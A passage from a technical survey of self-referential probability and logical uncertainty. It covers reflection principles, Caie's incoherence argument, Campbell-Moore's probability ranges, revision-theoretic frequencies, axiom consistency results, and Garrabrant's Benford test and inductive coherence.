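The existence proof for P does not carry over directly. It requires T to be consistent with R(P) for every coherent P, including one that gives "R is in R" a probability of 0.9, but an axiom that sets this probability to 1/2 conflicts with that P. A reply in the discussion raised this problem and said that the extension was still possible but needed further work that did not fit into the draft. Another reader later asked what had happened to unrestricted comprehension and apparently got no answer. The promised paper does not seem to have appeared.

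## Where self-referring probability fails, and other ways to build it

A reasoner whose P obeys the outer reflection principle knows each of its own probabilities to within any margin, one sentence at a time. It would be more useful if the reasoner also believed the general rule. Stated inside the language, that rule is the inner reflection principle:

for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, then Pr(⌜a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

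Jessica Taylor proved that no P gives this principle a positive probability, however small. In work with Christiano and Fallenstein, she had hoped for such a P because the reasoner could then condition on the principle, and might gain more self-knowledge by repeating the process.

### What the reasoner cannot believe about itself

Let C be the sentence "Pr is coherent and certain of T, and the inner reflection principle holds". If P is coherent, certain of T and obeys the outer principle, then P(C) = 0. A short proof uses the sentence G from the previous section, which is equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1":

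1. As the previous section showed, the outer principle forces P(G) to be 1.
2. Now suppose C, and reason inside T. If Pr(⌜G⌝) were below 1, the inner principle would give probability 1 to the statement that it is below 1. That statement is equivalent to G, and Pr is coherent and certain of T, so Pr(⌜G⌝) would be 1 after all. So Pr(⌜G⌝) is not below 1, and G is false.
3. T therefore proves that C implies "not G". So P(C) is at most P(not G), which is 0.

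The reasoner is certain that either its probabilities are incoherent or the inner principle fails for them. According to Taylor, some P that obeys the outer principle is certain of its own coherence. That P must therefore be certain that the inner principle is false, although the outer principle, which has the same form, holds for it. Taylor also said that a different coherent P can be certain of the inner principle but violates the outer one. Taylor had not written up a proof that either P exists.

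The proof uses only one instance of the inner principle, the one about G, so it would not help to replace the general rule with a separate statement for each sentence. Adding a margin of error does help. For any sentence φ and any rational ε above 0, P is certain that

if a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, then Pr(⌜a − ε < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b + ε⌝) > 1 − ε.

Suppose P assigned positive probability to an exception. It would then assign positive probability to Pr(⌜φ⌝) being between a and b, so P(φ) would have to be between a and b, inclusive. P(φ) would therefore be strictly inside the wider interval, and by the outer principle P would assign probability 1 to the wider claim. By the same principle, P would also assign probability 1 to the statement that the wider claim has a Pr above 1 − ε, so the exception would have probability 0.

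This covers each φ separately. It is less clear whether P can be certain of a single statement covering every φ at once. Christiano thought a suitable liar sentence would rule this out when ε is small, but he wanted somebody to check the argument and suspected it might rule out only something slightly stronger.

### Too many strict inequalities

Demski had a different worry about the outer principle, that it is only a one-way implication. Theories of truth that keep only "if A, then A is true" tend to make too many sentences true. Both a sentence and its negation can count as true, and the rule would hold trivially if every sentence did. Demski asked whether P could satisfy the outer principle in the same trivial way, by assigning probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b".

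A coherent P cannot assign probability 1 both to the statement that a sentence's Pr value is below 0.4 and to the statement that it is above 0.6, because Pr is a function symbol and gives each sentence only one value. Demski concluded that the excess was infinitesimal. P assigns probability 1 to slightly too many strict inequalities, such as Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, and to slightly too few non-strict ones.

This small excess leads to a larger problem, which Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, credits the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb with noticing. P gives probability 0 to each of the statements "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and to any finite number of them joined by "or". But "for some n, Pr(⌜G⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n" is equivalent to G, so its probability is 1. Gaifman's condition requires that probability to be the limit of the probabilities of the finite "or"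 statements, which is 0, so P fails the condition by the largest possible margin.

### Truth-tellers and Löb's theorem

A truth-teller is a sentence that asserts its own truth. The probabilistic version is a sentence K equivalent to "Pr(⌜K⌝) > a", where a is a rational number between 0 and 1. In the previous section, a was 1/2, and P(K) could be 0, 1/2 or 1. Maurmann (2014) points out in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* that, in general, P(K) can only be 0, a or 1. The outer principle does not determine which.

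Löb's theorem answers the corresponding question about provability. Let J be a sentence equivalent to "PA proves J". PA then proves "if PA proves J, then J", so by the theorem PA proves J. Maurmann looked for a probabilistic version of the theorem that would answer the question for the truth-tellers too.

The attempt starts from an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If we assume the sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof follows this argument with "provable" in place of "true". For the probabilistic version, let θ be any sentence, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if Pr(⌜L⌝) > 0, then Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1".

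1. Suppose P(L) > 0. By the outer principle, P is certain that Pr(⌜L⌝) > 0.
2. L and "Pr(⌜L⌝) > 0" together imply "Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1", so P gives that statement a positive probability.
3. If P gives a positive probability to Pr(⌜θ⌝) being at least 1, then P(θ) really is at least 1. So P(θ) = 1.

This proves that if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1. L is the same statement with Pr in place of P. To finish as in Löb's proof, we would have to conclude that P(L) = 1. But the argument stops here, because L is true if Pr(⌜L⌝) is exactly 0 or Pr(⌜θ⌝) is exactly 1, and the outer principle never makes P assign probability 1 to a statement that Pr has an exact value.

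If P(θ) is below 1, the results proved so far imply that P(L) = 0. P then assigns probability 1 to L being false, even though L is true of P itself. This is not a contradiction, because P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜L⌝) being above 0, and an infinitesimal value satisfies that condition. Maurmann tried making the strict inequalities in L non-strict and found that this only moves the problem, because step 1 needs a strict condition on Pr(⌜L⌝) and the missing last step needs a non-strict one.

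The most natural version of Löb's theorem for probabilities says that if P is certain of "if Pr(⌜Q⌝) is at least 0.9, then Q", then P is certain of Q. This is false when Q is the sentence 0 = 1. P(Q) is 0, so P is certain that Pr(⌜Q⌝) is below 0.9, and therefore certain of the conditional. But P is not certain that 0 = 1. PA avoids this kind of counterexample only because it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. Since this version of the theorem fails, the question of truth-tellers remains open.

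### Whether to allow such sentences

We could avoid all these difficulties by banning sentences that refer to their own probabilities. One way is to use a hierarchy of languages like Tarski's. Another is to treat "the probability of … is at least a" as an operator that attaches to a sentence as "not" does and never refers to the sentence's code. Campbell-Moore objects that neither method can express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because that statement generalises over all the sentences Billy might have beliefs about.

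Self-reference can also arise by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate, Smith, who says he does not have high credence (degree of belief) in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Smith will be the next Prime Minister, though he does not know it, so his remark is partly about his credence in that same remark. No rule of grammar could exclude the remark, because whether it refers to itself depends on who wins.

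The rest of this section compares several accounts by what they say about one sentence, S, for which

S ↔ Pr(⌜S⌝) < 1/2.

Under the outer principle, P(S) is exactly 1/2.

### Caie's case for incoherence

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie argues that sentences like S can make it rational to have incoherent credences. Part of his argument concerns an agent that knows its own mind, and so should be certain of its own credences. If its credence in S is below 1/2, it should be certain of that, and therefore certain of S, which contradicts a credence below 1/2. If its credence in S is at least 1/2, it should be certain of that, and therefore certain of "not S". Coherence would then require a credence of 0 in S, which contradicts a credence of at least 1/2. An incoherent agent can have a credence of 1/2 in S and 1 in "not S".

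Caie also reconsiders the usual arguments for coherence, including the accuracy argument. That argument measures how far a set of credences is from the truth, for example by adding up the squared errors. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth however the facts turn out. Caie objects that when the facts depend on the agent's credences, the agent should judge each set of credences only by the facts that would hold if it had them.

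| Credence in S | Credence in "not S" | S is then | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

By the usual argument, the last row is better than the first, because its credences are closer to the truth whether S is true or false. But an agent that lowered its credence in S to 0.25 would make S true, and its total error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. No coherent credences have a total error below 0.5, so by Caie's criterion the incoherent credences in the first row are the best available.

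Campbell-Moore replied in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie* (2015). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argues that the failure of introspection is not due to coherence. She also argues that Caie's accuracy criterion conflicts with Dutch book considerations, depends on how one measures inaccuracy, and itself leads to failures of introspection.

The point about introspection is the strongest, and S alone is enough to illustrate it. An agent with full self-knowledge would give credence 1 to every true statement about its own credences and 0 to every false one. If its credence in S is below 1/2, S is true and should get 1. If its credence is at least 1/2, S is false and should get 0. The agent fails either way, and the argument does not require its credences in S and "not S" to add up to 1. Caie's recommended agent also fails, because it gives credence 1/2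 to a false statement about itself.

The recommended credences also do badly as betting prices. A bookie can sell the agent a ticket on S for 0.5 and a ticket on "not S" for 1, collecting 1.5 and paying out only 1, since exactly one ticket wins. However, the bookie can profit from S at any price the agent sets. If the price of a ticket on S is at least 0.5, the ticket is worthless and the bookie sells it. If the price is below 0.5, the ticket pays 1 and the bookie buys it. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that an agent should not bet in line with its credences in this case.

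The choice of measure matters because measures weigh large and small errors differently. Suppose one agent is off by 0.5 about one sentence and exactly right about another, while a second agent is off by 0.3 about both. Squared error totals 0.25 for the first agent and 0.18 for the second, so the second does better. Under the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(1 − e) for an error of e, the totals are about 0.69 and 0.71, so the first does better. Both measures support coherence in the usual setting, but if an agent's credences help determine the facts, the best credences to adopt can depend on the measure.

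Caie's criterion may still be right for choosing what to believe when the belief has effects. As Campbell-Moore notes, sentences like S closely resemble situations where a person's confidence in something affects whether it happens. But treating a belief as an act with consequences greatly changes what accuracy is supposed to measure. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that a rational agent should suspend judgment on such sentences, which means having no precise credence in them.

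### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore's own account gives S a range of probabilities instead of a single value. It extends Kripke's method of building up a truth predicate in stages. Caie (2011) had already presented a semantics of this kind in *Paradox and Belief*, but Campbell-Moore's applies to a wider class of structures.

Her construction uses a set of possible worlds, each with the ordinary natural numbers, some empirical facts, and a probability measure that gives the agent's beliefs in that world. In her example, somebody draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells the agent only whether the ball is yellow. In the world where the ball is yellow, the agent gives that world probability 1. In the other two worlds, the agent gives probability 1/2 each to "the ball is blue" and "the ball is red".

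The sentences then get their values in stages:

1. Sentences that do not mention truth or probability get their values from the facts. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the others.
2. "The probability of φ is at least a" becomes true in a world once the agent there gives probability a or more to the worlds where φ is already true. It becomes false once so much probability has gone to worlds where φ is already false that φ can no longer reach a.
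3. "φ is true" gets the value that φ already has. "φ or ψ" becomes true when either part is true, and false when both are false.
4. The stages continue until a further stage would give no new values.

In the blue world, the first stage settles "the ball is blue", the second settles that its probability is 1/2, and the third settles that the agent is certain of this. Such sentences get sharp probabilities.

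Other sentences may get a value in only some worlds. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three worlds, and ψ is true in one, false in another and has no value yet in the third. The probability of ψ is then at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. "The probability of ψ is at least 0.3" is true, and "at least 0.7" is false, but "at least 0.5" has no value yet, because it depends on the third world.

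S never gets a value if the process starts with no values for such sentences. It could become true only after the agent gave more than half its probability to worlds where S was already false, and false only after the agent gave at least half to worlds where S was already true. Neither can happen first, so the probability of S ranges from 0 to 1. Truth-tellers get the same range, but the process never contradicts a starting assumption that a truth-teller is true in every world.

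In Campbell-Moore's finished model, sentences that never got a value count as not true, so the language does not have three truth values. Classical logic applies to statements about what is true or probable. But "the probability of S is at least 1/2" and "the probability of S is below 1/2" are both false in the model. Her language expresses the second as "the probability of 'not S' is above 1/2". The lower limit for "S or not S" is 0, and the upper limit for "S and not S" is 1, so the limits of a range do not behave like ordinary probabilities.

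In return, the agent can state two principles of introspection about itself. In Campbell-Moore's version of the first, if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least a, then the agent gives probability 1 to that statement. The second is the same principle for the statement's negation. Both hold whenever the agent, in each world, is certain of its own probability measure. For S, neither "the probability of S is at least 1/2" nor its negation is ever true in the required sense, so the principles require nothing and Caie's contradiction does not arise. Only the negative principle needs the word "true", but Campbell-Moore prefers to use it in both, since restricting introspection to positive statements would not be a systematic solution.

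The construction also satisfies a version of Gaifman's condition if each world's measure is additive over infinitely many cases: the lower limit for "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is the limit of the lower limits for the finite disjunctions, and likewise for the upper limits. Campbell-Moore gives axioms that match her models exactly, but only with the ω-rule, which lets one conclude "for all x, ψ(x)" from the premises ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Because the rule takes infinitely many premises, no computer could check every proof that uses it.

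### Frequencies in a sequence of revisions

The revision theory of truth starts from a guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly. Each new guess consists of the sentences that would be true under the previous one. The liar sentence alternates forever, because it comes out true whenever the previous guess excludes it and false whenever the previous guess includes it.

Leitgeb proposed using this instability to define probabilities and followed the process up to the first infinite stage. In *Probability for the revision theory of truth* (2019), Campbell-Moore, Leon Horsten and Leitgeb extended the method to later infinite stages. The probability of a sentence reflects how often it is true along the sequence, so the liar sentence gets 1/2. In the first infinite run, a sentence and the claim that it is true get the same probability, because the claim takes the same values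 one stage later.

The same idea works for sentences about probability if each new guess is the fraction of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. For S, let the first guess be 0:

| Stage | Guessed probability of S | S at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | true |
| 2 | 1/1 | false |
| 3 | 1/2 | false |
| 4 | 1/3 | true |
| 5 | 2/4 | false |
| 6 | 2/5 | true |
| 7 | 3/6 | false |

When the guess is below 1/2, S is true and the guess rises; otherwise S is false and the guess falls. The swings get smaller, and the guesses converge to 1/2, the value the outer principle also gives.

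The limit fails Gaifman's condition, for a reason that comes from Vann McGee's work on truth. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "at least one of the claims 'D is true', 'it is true that D is true', and so on, is false". Suppose the first guess is that no sentence is true. Then "D is true" is false at the first stage, so D is true. At the second stage "D is true" holds, but "it is true that D is true" does not, so D is true again. Each claim on the list becomes true at some stage and stays true, but at every finite stage some later claim is still false. Each claim therefore has probability 0 of being false, but the probability that at least one is false is 1.

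Interpreting the result as a degree of belief requires a further argument. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, describe the probability in this line of work as a semantic concept, distinct from the rational degrees of belief they study.

### Which axioms are consistent

Cieśliński and colleagues start with axioms for a probability symbol that can apply to sentences containing it, and ask which further principles they can add without contradiction. They keep classical logic throughout.

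Their basic calculus has the usual laws for "and", "or" and "not", and gives a purely mathematical sentence probability 1 exactly when it is true. Its necessitation rule gives probability 1 to anything the calculus proves. It does not include the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. Combining that principle with necessitation would produce a version of the liar paradox. The principle is also doubtful for degrees of belief, since people can be certain of things that are false.

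The basic calculus is consistent, has an interpretation over the ordinary numbers, and proves no new mathematics. It can neither prove nor refute S, so it cannot prove that the probability of S is below 1/2, or that it is at least 1/2. If it proved S, necessitation would give S probability 1, which would make S false. If it refuted S, the probability of S would be 0, which would make S true.

Few principles of self-knowledge are compatible with these axioms. The previous section derived a contradiction from "if φ has probability 1, then the statement that it does also has probability 1". The corresponding principle for probabilities below 1 also leads to a contradiction, and so does its converse. But one can consistently add the principle that if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain. These results concern principles that the calculus contains as axioms, and necessitation makes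 the reasoner certain of every axiom. A principle of introspection might therefore be true of a reasoner that isn't certain of it.

The calculus also cannot contain a general statement of its own necessitation rule. It proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If it also proved "everything this calculus proves has probability 1", it would prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

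More surprisingly, a principle that many philosophers had accepted without much argument also fails. Under this principle, the probability of φ, given that the probability of φ is a, should be a. Bas van Fraassen called it the uncontroversial part of his principle about trusting one's future beliefs. Let λ be equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 1", so that "the probability of λ is 1" is equivalent to "not λ".

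1. Suppose "the probability of λ is 1" has a positive probability. Given that statement, the principle requires λ to have probability 1. But the statement is equivalent to "not λ", so λ has probability 0 given that statement. This is a contradiction.
2. So "the probability of λ is 1" has probability 0. Since it is equivalent to "not λ", the probability of λ is 1.
3. The calculus has now proved that the probability of λ is 1. By necessitation, that statement has probability 1, which contradicts step 2.

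Van Fraassen's principle about future beliefs leads to a related problem. Cieśliński and colleagues show that if an agent obeys the principle and its probabilities will be the same tomorrow, it cannot be certain of that today.

Cieśliński and colleagues' second calculus adds Gaifman's condition. It is consistent, and the mathematics it proves is correct, but it is ω-inconsistent. For some property, it proves that some number has it, but also proves separately that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. These statements cannot all be true if the only numbers are the ordinary ones. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the first calculus.

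The second calculus can reproduce the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth, a classical theory with the same weakness. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, discuss a test of whether such theories deserve trust. A theory passes if one can consistently add the claim that everything it proves is true. The Friedman–Sheard theory fails because it is ω-inconsistent. The Kripke–Feferman theory, which supplies the truth axioms in Campbell-Moore's system, fails for a different reason. Her version proves the liar sentence and also proves that this sentence is not true, so adding the claim would make it inconsistent.

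### What each approach keeps

| Approach | Verdict on S | Logic | Sharp values | Additive over infinitely many cases | What the reasoner can say about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer reflection principle | 1/2 | Classical | Yes | No | Its probability for any given sentence, to within any margin |
| Caie's incoherent credences | 1/2, with 1 for "not S" | Classical | Yes | No, not even over two cases | That its credence in S is at least 1/2 |
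| Campbell-Moore's ranges | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Classical, but three-valued for what is "true" | Not for sentences like S | Yes, for each end of the range | General introspection, stated with "true" |
| Revision sequence | 1/2 | Classical | Yes, where the frequencies converge | Not at the first infinite stage | That φ and "φ is true" are equally probable |
| Basic calculus of Cieśliński and colleagues | Left open | Classical | Yes | Not required | That whatever it is certain of being certain of is certain |
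| The same calculus with Gaifman's condition | Left open | Classical | Yes | Yes, but ω-inconsistent | No general introspection |

A reasoner that has to act on its probabilities has good reason to want sharp values, since a range from 0 to 1 gives it no guidance. That favours the outer principle, which gives S a definite probability and keeps ordinary logic. The principle requires giving up Gaifman's condition, but for a reasoner about arithmetic this is a smaller loss than it seems. A coherent reasoner that is certain of PA and obeys the condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Campbell-Moore's models do this because every world in them has the ordinary numbers. They suit an agent that is uncertain about the world and about its own beliefs, but they can't represent uncertainty about an unproved theorem of arithmetic.

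The ω-inconsistency result also shows that this trade-off extends beyond these particular constructions. A reasoner that keeps classical logic, gives every sentence a sharp probability and is certain of its own axioms cannot add Gaifman's condition to those axioms and still be right about the ordinary natural numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open how far one could avoid this problem by giving probabilities only to sentences whose values depend on facts that don't involve the probability symbol. Sentences like S would then have no probability, much as measure theory leaves some sets without a size.

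## Assigning probabilities in limited time

A program whose probabilities are coherent only in the limit can assign a theorem any probability until it finds a proof. It may therefore assign a sensible probability to a claim about a distant digit of π only after calculating that digit, when an estimate is no longer useful.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a stricter rule in *Inductive Coherence* and attribute the approach to Demski. At stage n, the program must assign probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. This rule has the same weakness, because a theorem with a longer proof can still have any probability.

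Soares gives a practical case in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. An agent has to sort some data using one of two standard methods, quicksort or mergesort. It knows that quicksort is usually faster, but this dataset may be an exception. Running both would show which is faster, but would take longer than running either one alone. The agent has plenty of relevant knowledge, but ordinary probability theory provides no method for using it.

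Soares and Fallenstein set out the general problem in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, which MIRI released in January 2015. They say that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning exists. The reasoner has to consider some outcomes that are logically impossible. For example, a program that searches for a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, will either find one or not. One of these outcomes is logically impossible, but the reasoner cannot tell which. A theory therefore has to specify which impossible outcomes the reasoner should consider, and what probability the reasoner should give each one before calculating anything.

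### Checking only some of the constraints

Christiano's 2014 MIRI report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, suggests what he calls a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. He says the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency far enough for a bounded reasoner without losing the ability to make useful inferences and update correctly.

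A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a reasoner believes that a and b have opposite truth values, that b and c do, and that a and c do. These beliefs are inconsistent, since at least two of any three truth values must agree. An eight-row truth table would reveal the inconsistency, but a reasoner that does less computation might check only two sentences at a time. It could give each sentence probability 1/2 and, within each pair, give probability 1/2 to each way of having one true and one false. Every pair would then pass the check, and the reasoner would miss the inconsistency. Checking pairs takes far less computation, since the 300 basic sentences whose full truth table no real reasoner could check form only 44,850 pairs, with four rows each.

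When the reasoner learns that a is true, conditioning gives both b and c probability 0, because each is the opposite of a. But the reasoner was certain that exactly one of b and c is true. This ordinary update breaks a constraint that held before it, so a proposal of this kind needs constraints that a bounded reasoner can check and an update rule that preserves them.

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues group Christiano's report with Demski's prior as proposals that enforce more of the probability axioms as computing power grows. They object that such proposals make no use of frequencies. If 25% of the questions in some class have had the answer "true", a new question from that class should get a probability of about 0.25. A reasoner that aims only for good probabilities in the limit has no reason to do this, because each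 question in the class will eventually get 0 or 1.

Christiano's report also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so observations can be evidence about mathematics. For example, if several independently built calculators display the same product, that is evidence that the product is correct, even for someone who hasn't checked the multiplication.

### Asking harder questions as time grows

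MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Garrabrant's explanation that earlier approaches kept some logical omniscience because it makes a reasoner predictable, which allows researchers to prove that the reasoner behaves well. Some approaches assumed full omniscience and studied only the sentences that the axioms leave open. Others assumed it for a finite set of sentences or rules.

His alternative is to let a program run forever and ask whether its probabilities eventually become good. A single provable sentence is too easy a test, because any program that searches through all proofs will end up certain of it. The questions therefore have to get harder as the program gets more time. For example, they could be about digits of π at positions that grow far faster than the time allowed for each answer. The program never has time to calculate these digits, but it does well if its probability that the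 digit is 5 approaches 1/10 along the sequence.

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates this approach to a visit to MIRI in August 2014, when he and Demski discussed remote digits with its researchers. He soon proposed a specific test to a small group in Los Angeles. For about six months, the group found no algorithm that passed. In March 2015 he found one, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly". *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* reports that an approach modelled on Solomonoff's prior fails the test, and calls the failure surprising.

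### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) published the test and the algorithm in a preprint, also titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. The test uses a sequence of very large powers of 3, which they define with Donald Knuth's arrow notation:

- 3 ↑¹ k = 3ᵏ
- 3 ↑ⁿ 1 = 3
- 3 ↑ⁿ k = 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1))

The nth sentence in the sequence is "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1". For n = 1 the number is 27, and for n = 2 it is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, so both sentences are false. For n = 3 the number is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

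Benford's law gives a good guess. It states that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. Mathematicians have proved the law for the powers of 3. A number starts with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2). The logarithm of 3ᵏ is k × log₁₀(3), and because log₁₀(3) is irrational, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows, so the proportion below log₁₀(2) approaches log₁₀(2). Among the first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six start with a 1.

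This proof covers the powers of 3 as a whole, but the test uses only a few of them, very far apart. The right answer is 0.301 only if these few also follow Benford's law and no quick calculation gives better probabilities for some of them. If a shortcut showed that the first digit was always 1 when n is a multiple of 5, a good reasoner would use it. Both assumptions are unproved but plausible, and any other fast-growing sequence that satisfied them would also work in the test.

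To define the test, number all the sentences of standard set theory (ZFC) in a fixed order, and let M be a program that takes a number N and outputs a probability for the Nth sentence. M passes the Benford test if two things hold:

- Its running time on N is at most a constant times R(N) = T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N), where T is an increasing function with N ≤ T(N) ≤ 3 ↑ᵏ N for some fixed k.
- Its probabilities for the sentences about 3 ↑ⁿ 3 approach log₁₀(2) as n grows.

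The bound on T still allows enormous running times. But k is fixed while n keeps growing, so the numbers in the test eventually become too large to calculate in the time allowed.

A program that assigns probability 0.30103 to every statement passes the Benford test. The generalized Benford test rules out such a program by requiring the assigned probabilities to converge to the correct limit on every sequence of statements whose truth values look like independent tosses of a biased coin.

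### Irreducible patterns

The preprint calls such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. It is an infinite set S of sentences that ZFC can prove or refute, and a program must be able to recognise the members of S within the time T(N). The set must also resist every attempt to pick out a subset with a different frequency of truths. Let W be any program that selects members of S within the time T(N), and let K(W) be its length in bits. Among the first m sentences that W selects, let r be the fraction that are true. There must be one constant c for which

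|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

for every W and every m from 3 upwards, provided that W selects at least m sentences.

If c is 1 and W is 10 bits long, the formula allows r to differ from p by about 0.15 after 10,000 sentences and by about 0.016 after a million. The square roots come from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running average of real coin tosses strays from its expected value. If the allowance shrank faster, it would exclude sequences produced by real coin tosses. The factor K(W) is needed because there are many long programs, and some will select an unrepresentative run of sentences by chance. With these allowances, a sequence of truth values generated by coin tosses would almost surely be an irreducible pattern.

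Suppose instead that the truth values in S alternate between true and false. Half of the sentences are true, but S is not an irreducible pattern with probability 1/2, because a short program can pick every other sentence and so select only the true ones. The selected sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1. A reasoner that passes the generalized test must therefore assign them probabilities that approach 1, and assign the rest probabilities that approach 0.

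### The algorithm

The algorithm estimates a probability for sentence N by looking for a class of similar sentences, which statisticians call a reference class, and using the frequency of truths among those it has already decided. Choosing a class is difficult because a sentence belongs to many classes with different frequencies. The algorithm uses one set of programs, X, to propose classes and another, Y, to test them by selecting subsets.

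1. List the candidate probabilities P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. List the programs of up to log N bits that accept N within the time T(N). Each of them can serve as an X or as a Y.
3. For each pair X and Y, go through the earlier sentences that both accept, in order, and search for a proof or refutation of each within the time T(N). Stop at the first sentence that remains undecided. Let Q be the number of decided sentences and F the fraction of them that are true.
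4. Give the candidate P a penalty for this pair, which is the larger of

   K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).

5. For each P and Y, keep the penalty from the X that makes it smallest. Then take the largest of these over all Y, and output the P for which that number is smallest.

The penalty is high if the proposed class needs a long description, or if P differs from the observed frequency by more than chance would explain. Stopping at the first undecided sentence prevents bias. If proofs of the true sentences in a class were shorter than refutations of the false ones, a count that skipped undecided sentences would include too many true ones.

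Suppose there is a single 20-bit X and a single 5-bit Y, and 30% of the decided sentences are true. The penalty for P = 0.3 is 20, the length of X. After 10,000 decided sentences, the second quantity for P = 0.5 is about 2.7, so P = 0.5 has the same penalty of 20. After 100 million sentences, the penalty for P = 0.5 is about 234. The algorithm rejects the wrong value, but only after far more cases than a person would need.

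The main theorem states that the algorithm passes the generalized Benford test. If S is an irreducible pattern with probability p, the algorithm's outputs on the members of S approach p. The proof uses the program Z that recognises S, first as a proposed class and then as a challenge:

1. Let X be Z, and take a P within 1/N of p. Because S is irreducible, no Y can find a subset whose frequency differs much from p. The worst penalty for this P therefore stays below some constant C, however large N becomes.
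2. Now take any P that differs from p by at least ε, and let Y be Z. Whichever X the algorithm tries, it counts only sentences in S, and their frequency approaches p. If X is at least C bits long, the penalty is at least C. There are only finitely many shorter programs, and for each of them the second quantity grows with Q until it exceeds C.
3. So for large N, every P that differs from p by ε or more has a higher penalty than the best candidate, and the output must be within ε of p.

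The preprint conjectures that the sentences about 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀(2). If this is true, the algorithm also passes the original test.

The algorithm runs within the bound R(N). It tries about N values of P, up to N programs as X, up to N as Y, and up to N earlier sentences, hence the factor N⁴. Each simulation takes time proportional to T(N) × log T(N). But N is the position of a sentence in a list of all sentences, so a sentence that takes 100 bits to write can have an N of around 2¹⁰⁰, which makes N⁴ around 2⁴⁰⁰. The conference paper acknowledges that the algorithm has no practical use. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it guarantees nothing about any particular sentence.

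The algorithm gives each sentence only one probability. To track the probability of a sentence ψ over time, the preprint therefore uses "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on, which are equivalent to ψ but come later in the list, where the algorithm has more time. Their probabilities approach 1 if ZFC proves ψ and 0 if ZFC refutes it. For sentences that ZFC neither proves nor refutes, nobody had shown that these probabilities converge, let alone to coherent values.

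### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant now had an algorithm that handled apparently random sentences, and Demski's prior had a coherent limit. Garrabrant wanted one algorithm with both properties. As a step towards it, in July 2015 he defined uniform coherence, which he later called inductive coherence. It requires a reasoner to respect certain logical relations between sentences even before it can decide the sentences.

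Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability of φ at stage n, and let T again be a theory such as PA. A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is quickly computable if a program can output them in order, and reaches φₙ in a time that is at most polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Mₙ(0 = 1) approaches 0.
- If the sequence is quickly computable and T proves that each sentence implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
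- If three sequences are quickly computable, and for every n T proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

Let f be a program that, on each input n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Let φₙ be "f(n) = 0", let ψₙ be "f(n) = 1", and let χₙ be "neither φₙ nor ψₙ is true". An inductively coherent reasoner must eventually give these three sentences probabilities that sum to nearly 1, even if running f on input n takes far longer than the reasoner has.

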